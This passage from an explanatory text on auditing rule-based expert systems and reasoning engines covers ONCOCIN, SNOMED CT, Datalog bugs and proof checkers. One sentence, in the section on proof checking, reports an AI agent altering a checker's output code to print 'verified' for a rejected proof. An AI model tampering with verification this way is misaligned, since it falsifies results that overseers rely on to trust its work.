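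In C1, rules 80 and 76 also give different doses. With a previous dose of 300, rule 80 gives 250 and rule 76 gives 350. The checker reports no conflict because rule 76 is a *default* rule, which ONCOCIN tries only if no ordinary rule has set the dose. Rule 80 is an ordinary rule and applies in C1, so ONCOCIN doesn't try rule 76. In effect, rule 76 has an unwritten condition that no other rule gives a dose. Without that condition it would contradict rule 80, so a reader needs to know which rules are defaults and whether the engine tries them last.

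Defaults can also hide gaps. The default in Rule 76 covers C3 and C7, but the table doesn't show whether the oncologist considered those patients. The paper's example for the drug DTIC is more worrying. One rule cuts the dose to 25% when the white blood cell count is at least 1.5 thousand but below 2.0 thousand, another cuts it to 50% in a higher range, and the default is 100%. The checker found no problems, yet neither rule applies below 1.5 thousand, so on this table alone the patients with the fewest white cells would get the full dose. Another part of ONCOCIN may well postpone their treatment, but an auditor should ask to see the rule that does so.

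### Loops, dead ends and chains of rules

The ONCOCIN checker compares only rules that set the same quantity, but errors can also arise where one rule's conclusion feeds another rule's condition. *Checking an Expert Systems Knowledge Base for Consistency and Completeness* (Nguyen, Perkins and colleagues, 1985) describes CHECK, a program for Lockheed's expert systems that also looks for circular rules and for clauses that are unreachable or lead nowhere. *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness* (Nguyen, Perkins and colleagues, 1987) adds more checks, including one for unnecessary conditions. For example, if one rule opens the vents when it is hot and sunny, and another opens them when it is hot and not sunny, the condition about the sun is unnecessary in both.

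Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh (1992) explain how CHECK works in *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems*. For every pair of rules, it compares the two sets of conditions, the two conclusions, and each rule's conclusion with the other's conditions. A hundred rules make 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs. When one rule's conclusion appears among another's conditions, CHECK records a link. It then follows the links to find loops, which are paths that return to their starting point.

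A few small rules show what it can find:

| Fault | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Circular rules | Anyone with a degree is a graduate. Any graduate has a degree. | An engine looking for proof that Ann is a graduate looks for her degree, then for proof that she is a graduate, and so on. |
| Unreachable conclusion | A tenured teacher is a "profesor". | No other rule uses the misspelt word, and it is not an answer that the system reports. |
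| Dead-end condition | A rule applies only if the size is "huge", but users can enter only small, medium or large. | The rule can never apply. |
| Missing value | Small items have a low cost. Large items have a high cost. | The system has no cost for medium items. |

The loop need not cause trouble. The engine can exit it if a user can tell the system directly that Ann has a degree, and many engines also detect loops.

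Preece and colleagues sorted such faults into four types: redundancy, ambivalence, circularity and deficiency. They defined each type by what an engine can infer from the whole knowledge base, because comparing rules in pairs misses faults that involve longer chains. Suppose every professor has a PhD, everyone with a PhD has a bachelor's degree, and everyone with a bachelor's degree is a graduate. A fourth rule, that every professor is a graduate, is redundant because it follows from the other three together, so comparing two rules at a time won't reveal it. The designers may have added it as a shortcut to speed up the system. If so, anyone who later changes one of the other three rules needs to know about the shortcut.

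Ambivalence, the broader form of conflict, occurs when some acceptable input leads a knowledge base to a set of conclusions that experts have declared impossible. In an example from Preece in *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems*, one rule makes every teaching assistant a member of staff, and another makes every enrolled teaching assistant a student. If the experts have declared that nobody can be both staff and student, an enrolled teaching assistant produces a contradiction. A checker cannot find this contradiction from the rules alone, because they don't specify that "staff" and "student" exclude each other. At many universities a person can be both, so the mistake may be in the experts' declaration.

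Deficiency means that some acceptable input leads to no final answer. Missing rules, missing values or an infinite loop can cause it.

### Why a flagged rule may be correct

People who build these checkers speak of *anomalies* rather than errors. O'Keefe and O'Leary (1993), in *Expert system verification and validation*, define an anomaly as an unusual use of the knowledge representation, which may be a mistake or may be intentional. According to Suwa and colleagues, conflict is the only one of their inconsistencies guaranteed to be a true error. For example, if a patient can receive only one dose, two ordinary rules that give different doses for that patient cannot both be right.

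That guarantee depends on the quantity having a single value. O'Keefe and O'Leary note that some expert-system packages allow conflicting rules to offer several conclusions. A system that lists possible diagnoses may properly reach two from the same symptoms.

The effect of a redundant rule depends on how the engine uses its rules. ONCOCIN stops once a rule has set the dose, so a duplicate changes nothing. MYCIN, an earlier Stanford system for diagnosing infections, gives each conclusion a weight and combines the weights from all the rules that support it. If a rule with weight 0.6 appears twice, the combined weight is 0.6 + 0.6 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.84, although there is no new evidence. But an expert writing rules for such a system may deliberately add a narrower, overlapping rule so that a more specific finding gives the conclusion a little more weight. The checker cannot tell deliberate overlap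 from accidental overlap.

Many apparent gaps are combinations that never occur. *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, the book version of the ONCOCIN paper, gives the examples of pregnant men, who are ruled out by definition, and alcoholic infants, who are ruled out by circumstance. Experts can declare such combinations impossible so that the checker stops reporting them.

Even a false alarm can be useful. The checker once proposed a rule for a meaningless combination of values in ONCOCIN. When the builders discussed it, they realised that several yes-or-no parameters were really alternative values of a single parameter. For example, asking separately whether a disease is at an early, middle or late stage allows eight combinations of answers, five of which make no sense, while a single question with three possible answers allows only the valid ones.

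An anomaly can also be a symptom of a different fault. In the greenhouse, the rule for hot, sunny days looks redundant given the rule for hot days. But perhaps someone forgot to limit the shorter rule to days that are "hot and calm". Deleting the longer rule would then clear the warning, but the vents would still open in gales.

Some errors produce no anomaly. If a typist had entered 2,500 instead of 250 in rule 80, the checker would have reported the same conflict, redundancy and gaps, and nothing about rule 80.

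There is some evidence that the method finds real faults. Suwa and colleagues report that their checker suggested rules the oncologist had overlooked, and Preece reports that two later tools, KB-Reducer and COVER, detected faults in industrial systems already in use. However, Preece's *Building the Right System Right* examined the known studies of how well methods for checking knowledge-based systems work and found the evidence worryingly sparse. When a checker finds no faults, an auditor therefore has no good basis for estimating how many errors remain.

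### How quickly the combinations multiply

ONCOCIN's table, like the taxi's table of bridge, ferry and weekday, doubles in length with each added two-valued parameter. Parameters with more values make it grow faster, since *p* parameters with *m* values each give *m*ᵖ combinations. Preece and colleagues describe a knowledge base with only 144 rules and 49 three-valued parameters, which give 3⁴⁹, or about 2.4 × 10²³, combinations. A computer checking a million of them every second would need more than seven billion years.

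Sorting rules by drug and chemotherapy kept ONCOCIN's tables small, but some knowledge bases don't divide as evenly. Preece's group had two, with about 150 and 500 rules, in which over 90% of the rules set the same parameter. Sorting by parameter would have put nearly all of each knowledge base's rules into one large table.

COVER, the group's own tool, examined about 11,000 combinations for the knowledge base with 49 parameters. It starts with the smallest combinations, and when it finds one that no rule covers, it skips every larger combination that contains it. It also checks parameters together only if existing rules connect them, so it may miss cases that the expert forgot. For example, an expert who forgot about patients who have had both kidney disease and radiation would have written no rule to connect the two, and COVER may never check that combination.

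### What a name contributes

Every check so far would give the same result if NORMALCOUNTS were named P1. The checks are therefore easy to automate, but they depend little on what the rules are about. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, warned that English names for symbols can suggest content that a program does not have. In a passage quoted in *wishful mnemonics* (2023), McDermott imagines a researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND. By using that name, the researcher assumes what they have to show. If they called the loop G0034, they would have to convince people by what the loop does.

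*Truly Part of You* (Read the Sequences) discusses another of McDermott's examples, a program that represents the idea that happiness is a state of mind by linking the symbol HAPPINESS to the symbol STATE-OF-MIND. Renaming the second symbol G1073 makes the link look much less impressive. If both symbols are renamed, a reader can tell only that one unknown thing is a kind of another.

An auditor can try the same test on ONCOCIN. Rule 80 becomes "if P1 is yes, P2 is 1 and P3 is 1, then P4 is 250". As with the taxi's *Links*, the engine would reason as before, and the auditor could still predict its conclusions. But the auditor could no longer tell from the rule that P4 is a dose, or judge whether 250 is a safe one. Readers of the original rule made that judgement from their own knowledge of medicine, prompted by the names.

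Names can also mislead reviewers. NORMALCOUNTS sounds like it means that the patient's blood counts are in the normal range, but it is defined to mean only that they do not call for a lower dose. Counts can be below the normal range without calling for a lower dose. A doctor who relied on the names alone when reviewing the rules could approve one that does something different from what they had in mind.

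### Medical terms in SNOMED CT

SNOMED CT is a standard vocabulary for electronic health records, with about 300,000 concepts. Each concept has a full name and often several synonyms for people to read. It also has axioms, which are logical sentences that an inference engine can use. For example, the axioms for "fracture of tibia" define it as an injury of the tibia and a fracture of the lower leg, with fracture as the type of damage and the tibia bone as the site.

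In *Scrutinizing the axiomatic basis of SNOMED CT*, Rodrigues, Schulz and Rector compared the January 2017 release of SNOMED CT with a draft of ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. They took ICD-11 classes for circulatory and digestive diseases whose names matched one or more SNOMED CT concepts, and checked whether the SNOMED CT axioms expressed what ICD-11 meant by the class. The axioms did not do so in 138 of 364 circulatory cases (38%) and 150 of 424 digestive cases (35%), and a reviewer who relied on matching names would have missed these mismatches. Two master's students made the comparisons, one for each chapter, under the same senior expert, so the exact percentages depend on individual judgement.

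The missing part was often an adjective. In constrictive pericarditis, a stiffened sac around the heart prevents it from filling properly, but the concept's axioms did not represent "constrictive". The axioms for "hypertensive crisis" also left out "crisis". An auditor who replaced these names with codes could not have recovered the missing words from the axioms.

"Hypertension" caused a subtler problem. Doctors who use the word by itself usually mean high pressure in the arteries that supply the body, and the axioms for "essential hypertension" mention raised blood pressure there. They omit the meaning of "essential", which is that no other disease is the cause. The axioms for "pulmonary hypertensive arterial disease", which involves high pressure in the arteries of the lungs, gave its site but did not mention pressure. A search using these axioms to find disorders with raised blood pressure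 would return the first disease and miss the second. The editors could not reuse the existing concept of raised blood pressure for this disease, because doctors understand it to refer to the body's arteries. Rodrigues and colleagues propose stating separately that the quantity is blood pressure, that it is abnormally high and that the site is the pulmonary artery.

SNOMED CT classes a concept as primitive if its axioms describe it without fully defining it. Among the concepts that were the only name match for a circulatory class, 91% of those with inadequate axioms were primitive, compared with 21% of those with adequate axioms. An auditor with limited time could therefore start with the primitive concepts, although some fully defined concepts also had inadequate axioms.

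The study also counted 24,782 cases in which two active concepts shared a term. For example, "analgesic" names both a product and the substance in it. People can usually tell from the context which one a doctor means, but an engine uses whichever concept someone selected.

Sometimes the formal language cannot express the name. SNOMED CT's language has no "not", so it cannot directly define a "non-traumatic tear of meniscus", a tear in knee cartilage that was not caused by an injury. Treating it as a degenerative tear would be wrong, since inflammation and developmental problems can also cause non-traumatic tears. Rodrigues and colleagues suggest handling such cases with a search that finds all tears of the meniscus and removes the traumatic ones.

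More broadly, they recommend developing the axioms independently of the everyday terms and attaching the terms afterwards. Clinical language is brief and relies on context that doctors share. An editor who starts from a familiar term can easily leave that context out of the axioms without noticing.

### How much the rest of the system fixes meaning

McDermott's test can seem too strict, because even a physics textbook would look empty if codes replaced every word. The textbook's equations would still rule out most interpretations of the codes. Similarly, the axioms for a fracture of the tibia restrict what its symbol can stand for by linking it to injuries, bones and the lower leg.

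In *What Did You Mean by That?*, Rapaport defends a strong version of this reply. If the things symbols stand for are themselves represented inside the system, relations among symbols can be enough for the kind of meaning a computational theory of language needs. The foreword to Fetzer (1991), *Epistemology and Cognition*, summarises objections from two critics. Neal Jahren argues that Rapaport's defence assumes what it should prove, that people process language as a computer would. Yorick Wilks, writing about logic-based systems, doubts that a network of inferences is enough for having something in mind.

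An auditor only needs to know whether a symbol behaves as its name leads people to expect, without settling whether the system has anything in mind. Relations among symbols cannot guarantee that a symbol behaves this way. Suppose that every sentence in the greenhouse's knowledge base treats the north vent and the south vent alike. Swapping the two names throughout would change none of the relations. A symbol stands for the north vent because commands containing it move the motor on the north side, so the auditor has to check the wiring as well as the sentences.

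Experts can supply much of what the relations leave unspecified, provided they review what the engine will use. Both the oncologists and the programmers working on ONCOCIN found the checker's tables much easier to interpret than a list of separate rules. For a vocabulary like SNOMED CT, a reviewer could hide a concept's name, show a doctor only its axioms in plain English and ask which disease they describe. A doctor who saw only "a disorder of the pulmonary artery" would have no reason to answer "pulmonary hypertension".

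## Checking the program that stores and reasons with the sentences

Even if the greenhouse rules have passed every earlier check and the grower has confirmed that each one is true, the controller can still do the wrong thing. The program can make mistakes when it stores the rules, finds the ones relevant to a question or draws conclusions from them. At the implementation level, an auditor checks whether the program draws conclusions that do not follow from the stored sentences or misses ones that do, how it handles unstated facts, and whether its lookups return every relevant sentence.

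### False answers and missing answers

Mature engines can get very small problems wrong. In *Finding Cross-rule Optimization Bugs in Datalog Engines*, Zhang, Wang and Rigger (2024) tested four engines for Datalog, a language of if-then rules that derive new facts from stored ones. In one test, the engine μZ stored two pairs of numbers, (29, 29) and (80, 80). The rule was to return the second number of any pair whose first number is above 71, unless the second number is 8. The correct answer is 80, but μZ also returned 29, so its reasoning was unsound. The file also contained three rules unrelated to the pairs, yet deleting any one of them removed the false answer.

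Another engine, CozoDB, missed an answer. The test can be pictured as a map with two one-way roads, one from place 0 to place 1 and one from place 1 back to itself. CozoDB had to find every place from which a driver can travel two roads in a row. Both places qualify, since a driver at 0 can go to 1 and then round the loop, but CozoDB returned only place 1. The developers traced the fault to their version of a standard shortcut that saves an engine from deriving the same facts repeatedly. The fault appeared only when a rule derived the existence of place 1, not when the same information was stored as a plain fact, although anyone reading the sentences would call the two versions equivalent.

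Some engines also stop early by design. If a route planner stops after ten seconds and prints "no route found", a passenger can't tell whether it finished searching. An auditor can test for this by asking a question whose answer takes a long chain of rules, then lowering the time limit until the engine no longer finds the answer. The message it prints then should differ from the one it prints when it completes a search and finds nothing.

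### Facts that nobody stated

Suppose the greenhouse has the rule "if there is no gale warning, open the vents", and the weather feed has failed, so the knowledge base contains nothing about gales. Under the *closed-world assumption*, any statement the knowledge base does not entail counts as false, so the engine concludes that there is no gale warning and opens the vents. Engines usually apply the assumption through *negation as failure*, which means they treat a statement as false if they try to derive it and fail. An engine without the assumption would draw no conclusion about a gale warning and would not open the vents.

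It is reasonable to assume that a missing fact is false in a railway timetable, where a train that isn't listed doesn't run, but dangerous to assume this in a weather feed. The auditor therefore has to ask whether someone guarantees that the list is complete for each kind of fact.

MYCIN, the Stanford system for diagnosing infections, did not make the assumption. *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* explains that when no rule could establish a value, MYCIN treated that value as unknown. An expert who wanted a default had to write it as a rule, so a reviewer could read it along with the other rules. Like ONCOCIN, MYCIN had to try default rules last, and its builders changed the engine to ensure that it did.

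Programs that check rules also make assumptions about missing facts. According to Preece, KB-Reducer treats an input as false if nobody supplies it. Its report on a system like MYCIN could therefore be wrong about patients whose records are incomplete.

If the rules contain "not", negation as failure can also make an incomplete engine unsound, by turning a missing answer into a false one. For example, if the road map also has a rule that a place is a dead end when no two-road trip starts there, an engine that left place 0 out of its earlier answer will assert that place 0 is a dead end. To find out which convention an engine follows, an auditor can remove one fact at a time from a test case and note whether the answer changes to "no", to "unknown" or to a question for the user.

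### Storage and lookup

Engines usually use an index to find the sentences likely to matter, rather than reading every stored sentence. The manual for SWI-Prolog, a version of the widely used logic programming language Prolog, describes indexing on a relation's first argument as the baseline. With Links(GoldenGateBridge, SanFrancisco, MarinCounty), that makes it quick to look up a bridge by name, but a search by destination may run through different code. A bug in the code for one kind of search can hide a sentence that the other finds.

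The release notes in SICStus Prolog's *14.20.2 Bugs Fixed* list a fault of this sort, in which a built-in lookup "would lose solutions" when the caller had already filled in its second argument. An auditor can test for such faults by asking the same question in every form. Each of the three arguments of *Links* can be filled in or left blank, which gives 2³ = 8 forms, and all of them should return the sentence about the Golden Gate Bridge.

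If the facts are stored in an ordinary database, that database needs testing too. Zhang and Rigger (2025), in *Constant Optimization Driven Database System Testing*, found 45 previously unknown bugs in five mature products, including SQLite and MySQL. Of these, 24 were logic bugs, which produce wrong results without an error message.

### When the order of rules changes the outcome

In a *production system*, a rule's second half is an action, which may add statements to a working memory or delete them. The engine finds all the rules whose conditions hold, chooses one, carries out its action and starts again. Its method of choosing is called *conflict resolution*. The engine might choose the first rule in the file, the rule with the most conditions or the rule that matches the newest facts.

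Consider two greenhouse rules:

1. If the air is hot and the outside air is cooler, open the vents and delete "the air is hot".
2. If the air is hot, send the grower a message.

Someone reading these as logic would expect the vents to open and the grower to get a message on a hot afternoon with cooler air outside. But if the engine runs rule 1 first, it deletes the statement that rule 2 depends on, and the grower never gets the message. Both results occur only if rule 2 runs first. If the engine follows the order of the file, swapping the two rules changes its behaviour. An engine that gives priority to the rule with more conditions will run rule 1 first whatever their order in the file. A program that compares the rules in pairs would find no conflict, since opening the vents and sending a message are compatible.

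Preece wrote in 1994 that anomaly-finding tools considered only this logical, or declarative, reading, which was "too approximate" for them to be very effective on highly procedural systems. For example, KB-Reducer's results are fully meaningful only if the engine applies every rule as soon as its condition holds, never withdraws a conclusion and has all its inputs before it starts. The two greenhouse rules break the first two requirements. Preece thought that KB-Reducer could still be useful when an engine departed from the requirements to some extent. However, an auditor should establish how far the engine departs from them before relying on a report of no anomalies. Several groups had begun to verify production rules by checking what the engine does with them, although Preece knew of only one such method that had worked on an industrial scale.

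### MYCIN's rule numbers and its therapy code

MYCIN worked backwards from a goal, asking the doctor for facts as its rules required them. Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, describes how it chose what to pursue next. To find the kind of meningitis, for example, it collected every rule that drew a conclusion about it and tried them in numerical order, which was just the order in which they had been entered. MYCIN considered alcoholism before steroids because the alcoholism rule was number 535 and the steroid rule was number 543. The numbering was often the only reason for the order of the questions, though a doctor watching them might have inferred a diagnostic strategy.

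The numbering had much less effect on the diagnosis. Most of MYCIN's rules gave uncertain evidence, so the engine tried every rule about a hypothesis instead of stopping at the first success. Its builders therefore considered the order unimportant. But the questions seemed unfocused, and when doctors complained, the builders added a fixed set of opening questions for each new topic.

A rule's author, however, chose the order of the conditions within it. Rule 543 checks that the infection is meningitis before it checks that the infection is bacterial. This order reflects how a doctor works, but MYCIN did not record the reason for it. Clancey found that the order of conditions sometimes "counts for everything", and that some rules existed mostly to control when others ran, though all the rules looked alike in a printout.

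MYCIN's builders first wrote its drug selection as LISP code rather than as rules. The explanation facility answered doctors' WHY and HOW questions by citing rules, so it could not justify a choice of drug in the way it justified a diagnosis. An auditor who read only the rules would have learned how MYCIN identified an infection but not how it chose a treatment. Clancey later rewrote this part so that an algorithm proposed treatments and rules evaluated them, but the team still could not express the whole algorithm as rules.

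### Comparing answers

One way to find an engine's faults is to give several engines the same input and compare their answers. Brummayer and Järvisalo (2010), in *Testing and Debugging Techniques for Answer Set Solver Development*, did this with answer-set solvers, which take rules that may include "not" and look for a set of conclusions, called an answer set, that satisfies them all. They generated 10,190 random programs of the simplest class in an hour. On two of them, the solver Clasp wrongly reported that no answer set existed, and two other solvers returned a few invalid ones. A proposed answer set is easy to verify, so a single valid one shows that every solver reporting "none" is wrong. The choice of test problems mattered a great deal, since another 8,850 that the researchers had translated from a simpler logic revealed no defects in any solver.

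The researchers also took a majority vote among the solvers, and in every case only the faulty solver's answer differed from the majority's. Such votes are less reliable when solvers share code. One of the solvers, GnT2, ran another, Smodels, internally, so a bug in Smodels could make both give the same wrong answer.

Engines can also give different answers when neither has a bug. *Uncovering Systematic Blind Spots in Graph Database Testing* (2026) describes a query on which two graph databases, Neo4j and Memgraph, returned different numbers of rows. The data included a link from an item to itself. Neo4j counts such a link in one direction and Memgraph counts it in both, and each applied its convention consistently. An auditor would have to find out which convention the people who wrote the knowledge base intended.

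Datalog engines differ so much in syntax and features that Zhang and colleagues compared each engine with itself. Their tool ran a set of rules together, then one rule at a time, feeding the results of each rule to the next. The two answers should match. The tool found 30 bugs in three of the four engines tested, and 13 of them caused wrong results without an error message. Developers had confirmed or fixed 19 of the 30 when the paper appeared.

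*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) explains a similar trick for databases that record some values as unknown. Any condition must be true, false or unknown for each row. If a greenhouse has 120 temperature readings, the number above 30 °C, the number not above 30 °C and the number for which the comparison is unknown must add up to 120. If they add up to 118, a tester can tell there is a bug without knowing the correct readings.

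These methods still find many bugs. *Typed Template Fuzzing* (2026) reports 135, 128 of them new, from a six-month campaign of testing compilers, databases and logic solvers. But however many answers match, the next one could still be wrong.

### Proofs that a separate program can check

An engine can instead supply a proof with each answer. A small separate program checks the proof, so the auditor doesn't have to trust the engine. Tantow, Gerlach and colleagues built such a checker for Datalog in *Verifying Datalog Reasoning with Lean*. They wrote it in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify mathematical proofs, and proved that it accepts exactly the valid derivations.

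The proof has the shape of a tree, with the conclusion at the top and stored facts at the bottom. At each step, the checker looks for a rule that yields the statement above from those directly below it. Suppose a rule allows a trip from *x* to *z* if there are trips from *x* to *y* and from *y* to *z*. In one test, researchers altered a proof so that a trip from *a* to *d* rested on three shorter trips. The checker rejected it because no rule has three such conditions. Checking is also fast. An engine derived more than 1.8 million facts from a medical vocabulary in 7.8 seconds, and the checker verified 1,000 randomly chosen conclusions in less than half a second.

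A tree shows only that a conclusion follows, so Tantow and colleagues provide a second check for conclusions the engine missed. It applies every rule in every possible way to the full set of facts and looks for results that are not in the set. Given CozoDB's answer about the road map, this check would combine the road from 0 to 1 with the loop at 1 and report that place 0 is missing. The current version is too slow for large sets of facts. Neither check handles rules with "not".

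A reply that no solution exists is harder to confirm, because there is no solution to inspect. *Inconsistency Proofs for ASP* (2019) proposed that answer-set solvers write out their reasoning in a form that a simple program could follow. The basic method works like this. Suppose the greenhouse has four requirements for its two vents:

1. The north vent is open or the south vent is open.
2. The north vent is open or the south vent is shut.
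3. The north vent is shut or the south vent is open.
4. The north vent is shut or the south vent is shut.

The solver's first step is "the north vent is open, by 1 and 2". To check it, the checker assumes the north vent is shut. Requirement 1 then forces the south vent open, which breaks requirement 2, so the step is valid. The second step is "contradiction, by the first step, 3 and 4". With the north vent open, requirement 3 forces the south vent open, which breaks requirement 4. The solver may have searched for hours to find these steps, but the checker only has to follow the references in them.

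*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) applied this approach to clingo, a leading answer-set system that contains a later version of clasp. AI agents modified clingo to write proofs and built two checkers, each with a machine-checked argument that it accepts only correct answers. Of 16,015 runs, 322 used options that the proof format does not support. Both checkers accepted the proofs from 15,662 of the remaining 15,693 runs, and the other 31 produced no valid proof. Writing the proofs made solving take about 16% longer.

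The work also exposed a fault in clasp itself. With greenhouse names in place of the original letters, the program that triggers it has two rules:

1. If there is no gale warning or the north vent is open, each of the two vents may be open or shut.
2. The north vent must be open.

The program has two solutions, the north vent alone or both vents, because nothing in it gives a gale warning, but clasp reported that there were none. The fault affects only programs written directly in clasp's internal format, because clingo's usual front end avoids the form that triggers it. The maintainers fixed the fault within three days of the bug report.

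### What a checked proof leaves open

A valid proof shows that one answer follows from the rules as the checker read them. The rules may still be false, as an ONCOCIN rule with a mistyped dose would be. *Algebraic World Model* (2026) reports an experiment with rules that describe games, in which two checking procedures rejected all 12 invalid proofs but neither detected the errors the researchers planted in the rules.

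The proof may also be about a different input from the one the solver was given. Philipp gave a solver named Sundance the statement that *x* is 1, withdrew it, and then stated that *x* is 2. Sundance ignored the withdrawal and proved that the two statements contradict each other. The proof was valid, and a verified checker accepted it, although the real input contained no contradiction. A checker therefore has to read the original input, including any withdrawals, instead of accepting the solver's version. Philipp's answer-set checkers do read the program, but only after a front end has replaced general rules with their particular cases, a step they do not check.

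Checkers can have bugs too. Philipp found defects in three existing checkers, including drat-trim, which read the number −010 as −8 because of the leading zero and so treated two statements about different things as contradictory. The September release notes for Lean (Lean, 2026) list three soundness bugs, all found through AI testing and since fixed. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes an account of another bug, which allowed a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, in July 2026.

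*The Equational Theories Project* (2025) recommends running proofs through independently written checkers as a safeguard. Philipp's two checkers use different tools and separate code, but AI models from a single family wrote both, so both may contain the same mistake about what the rules mean. Philipp therefore publishes a list of everything a user still has to trust, including the compilers, the programs that read the input and the code that prints the verdict. The list includes the printing code because an AI agent, in a test of the safeguards, altered it so that it could print "verified" for a proof the checker had rejected.

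## Tracing a wrong answer to the level at fault

Some faults survive every check that people make before a system runs, and people discover them only when someone gets a wrong answer. It is better to find the level at fault before changing anything than to repair the first thing that looks suspicious. A programmer who rewrites the inference engine because of one false sentence in the knowledge base leaves that sentence in place and may add a bug.

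Suppose the system has given an answer that is false. An investigator can ask three questions in order:

1. Do the stored sentences entail the answer? If not, the engine derived something it had no right to derive, and the fault is at the implementation level.
2. If they do, does each sentence behind the answer mean what its authors intended? If one does not, the fault is at the logical level.
3. If they all do, the authors intended something false, and the fault is at the knowledge level.

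The order works because true sentences never entail a false one. If the investigator finds that a false answer follows from the sentences, at least one of them must be false, and the investigator then has to find out whether someone wrote it badly or believed something untrue. The sentences include whatever the system acquired during the case, such as a reading from a broken thermometer.

A missing answer can be traced in a similar way. If the sentences in the knowledge base entail the answer, the engine failed to find it. If they don't, the investigator checks the written description of what the system should know. If the answer follows from that description, someone left out a sentence or wrote one incorrectly. Otherwise, the designers never supplied the knowledge.

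The investigator cannot rely on the system's own engine to check whether the sentences entail an answer, because the engine may be at fault. The check needs a derivation by hand, a second engine or a separate proof checker. There may also be more than one fault, so it helps to ask the system the same question again after each repair.

### Three taxis that cannot find Marin County

A passenger in San Francisco asks for Marin County, and the taxi replies that it has found no route. Its knowledge base contains a rule that if a link joins one place to another, there is a route from the first place to the second. At least three faults could produce this reply:

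- **A fact never known.** The designers copied their links from a map that stops at the city's shoreline. They never listed the Golden Gate Bridge, and no sentence mentions it.
- **Arguments in the wrong order.** The designers listed the bridge, but someone typed Links(SanFrancisco, GoldenGateBridge, MarinCounty). This means that San Francisco is a link joining the Golden Gate Bridge to Marin County.
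- **A broken index.** The sentence is correct, but the index that finds links by their starting place has lost its entry for San Francisco.

ASKing about the link in several forms helps separate them. In the table, a question mark stands for a blank for the engine to fill, and no other sentence mentions the bridge or either place.

| Question | Fact never known | Wrong order | Broken index |
|---|---|---|---|
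| Links(?, SanFrancisco, ?) | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| Links(GoldenGateBridge, ?, ?) | nothing | nothing | San Francisco to Marin County |
| Links(?, ?, MarinCounty) | nothing | "San Francisco", starting from the Golden Gate Bridge | Golden Gate Bridge, starting from San Francisco |

The route planner's only query is the question in the top row, so the passenger gets the same reply in each case. With the broken index, the stored sentence and the rule entail a route, so the fault is in the engine. In the other two cases they don't, and the designers' list of bridges shows which fault occurred. If the Golden Gate Bridge is on the list, someone typed the sentence wrongly, and if it isn't, the designers never supplied the fact.

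If the owner TELLs each taxi the correct sentence, the symptom could disappear in all three, but none would be fully repaired. Re-entering the sentence may restore San Francisco to the broken index but not the other lost entries. The taxi with the mistyped sentence would keep that sentence and still believe that San Francisco is a road out of the Golden Gate Bridge. The map that stops at the shoreline probably omits the Bay Bridge to Oakland as well.

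### How a finger amputation became a hand amputation

In the taxi example, one sentence was missing, wrong or lost, but in a large knowledge base a wrong answer may depend on several sentences that each look reasonable. SNOMED CT, the vocabulary for health records, once contained axioms that entailed that every amputation of a finger is an amputation of a hand. A hospital using it to count patients who had lost a hand would have included patients who had lost a finger. *Debugging SNOMED CT Using Axiom Pinpointing in the Description Logic EL+* (Baader and Suntisrivaraporn, 2008) explains the error with a model of twelve axioms.

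The axioms use four pieces of notation:

- A ⊑ B means that every A is a B.
- A ≡ B means that every A is a B and every B is an A.
- A ⊓ B means things that are both A and B.
- ∃site.A means things that have an A as their site, and ∃part.A means things that are part of an A.

SNOMED CT has up to three concepts for each body part. "Entire hand" covers whole hands, "hand part" covers any part of a hand short of the whole, and "hand structure" covers both. Specialists call this arrangement an SEP triplet, for structure, entire and part. It was meant to compensate for SNOMED CT's logic, which could not express the general rule that a part of a part is itself a part.

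| | Axiom | In English |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AmpOfFinger ≡ Amp ⊓ ∃site.FingerStructure | An amputation of finger is an amputation sited in a finger structure. |
| 2 | AmpOfHand ≡ Amp ⊓ ∃site.HandStructure | An amputation of hand is an amputation sited in a hand structure. |
| 3 | InjToFinger ≡ Inj ⊓ ∃site.FingerStructure | An injury to finger is an injury sited in a finger structure. |
| 4 | InjToHand ≡ Inj ⊓ ∃site.HandStructure | An injury to hand is an injury sited in a hand structure. |
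| 5 | EntireFinger ⊑ FingerStructure | An entire finger is a finger structure. |
| 6 | FingerPart ⊑ FingerStructure ⊓ ∃part.EntireFinger | A finger part is a finger structure and part of an entire finger. |
| 7 | EntireHand ⊑ HandStructure | An entire hand is a hand structure. |
| 8 | HandPart ⊑ HandStructure ⊓ ∃part.EntireHand | A hand part is a hand structure and part of an entire hand. |
| 9 | EntireUpperLimb ⊑ UpperLimbStructure | An entire upper limb is an upper limb structure. |
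| 10 | UpperLimbPart ⊑ UpperLimbStructure ⊓ ∃part.EntireUpperLimb | An upper limb part is an upper limb structure and part of an entire upper limb. |
| 11 | FingerStructure ⊑ HandPart | A finger structure is a hand part. |
| 12 | HandStructure ⊑ UpperLimbPart | A hand structure is an upper limb part. |

The wrong answer follows from four axioms. By axiom 1, an amputation of finger is an amputation sited in a finger structure. By axiom 11, that finger structure is a hand part. By axiom 8, the hand part is a hand structure. The operation is therefore an amputation sited in a hand structure, which by axiom 2 makes it an amputation of hand.

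The conclusion no longer follows if any one of these axioms is removed, so axioms 1, 2, 8 and 11 form a *minimal axiom set* for it, the only one in this model. The derivation also shows that the engine's inference was correct. The problem is that people understand "amputation of hand" as the removal of a whole hand, while axiom 2 also covers the removal of any part of one.

Deleting either axiom 8 or axiom 11 would remove the error, but it would also remove the conclusion that an injury to a finger is an injury to the hand. That conclusion is sensible, since a doctor searching for hand injuries would want to find a crushed finger. The only minimal set of axioms that entails it is 3, 4, 8 and 11. Deleting either axiom would also remove the conclusion that a finger is part of the upper limb, which depends on axioms 5, 8, 10, 11 and 12.

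To repair the error, an editor must rewrite both axiom 1 and axiom 2 so that the sites are an entire finger and an entire hand. If the editor rewrites only axiom 1, the error returns through axiom 5, because an entire finger is still a finger structure and therefore a hand structure. If the editor rewrites only axiom 2, the hand error disappears, but removing a fingertip still counts as an amputation of the finger.

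### Searching 379,704 axioms

The January 2005 release of SNOMED CT had 379,704 axioms, too many for anyone to read through to find the few that produce a given conclusion. Finding those few is called *axiom pinpointing*, and Baader and Suntisrivaraporn compared three ways of doing it.

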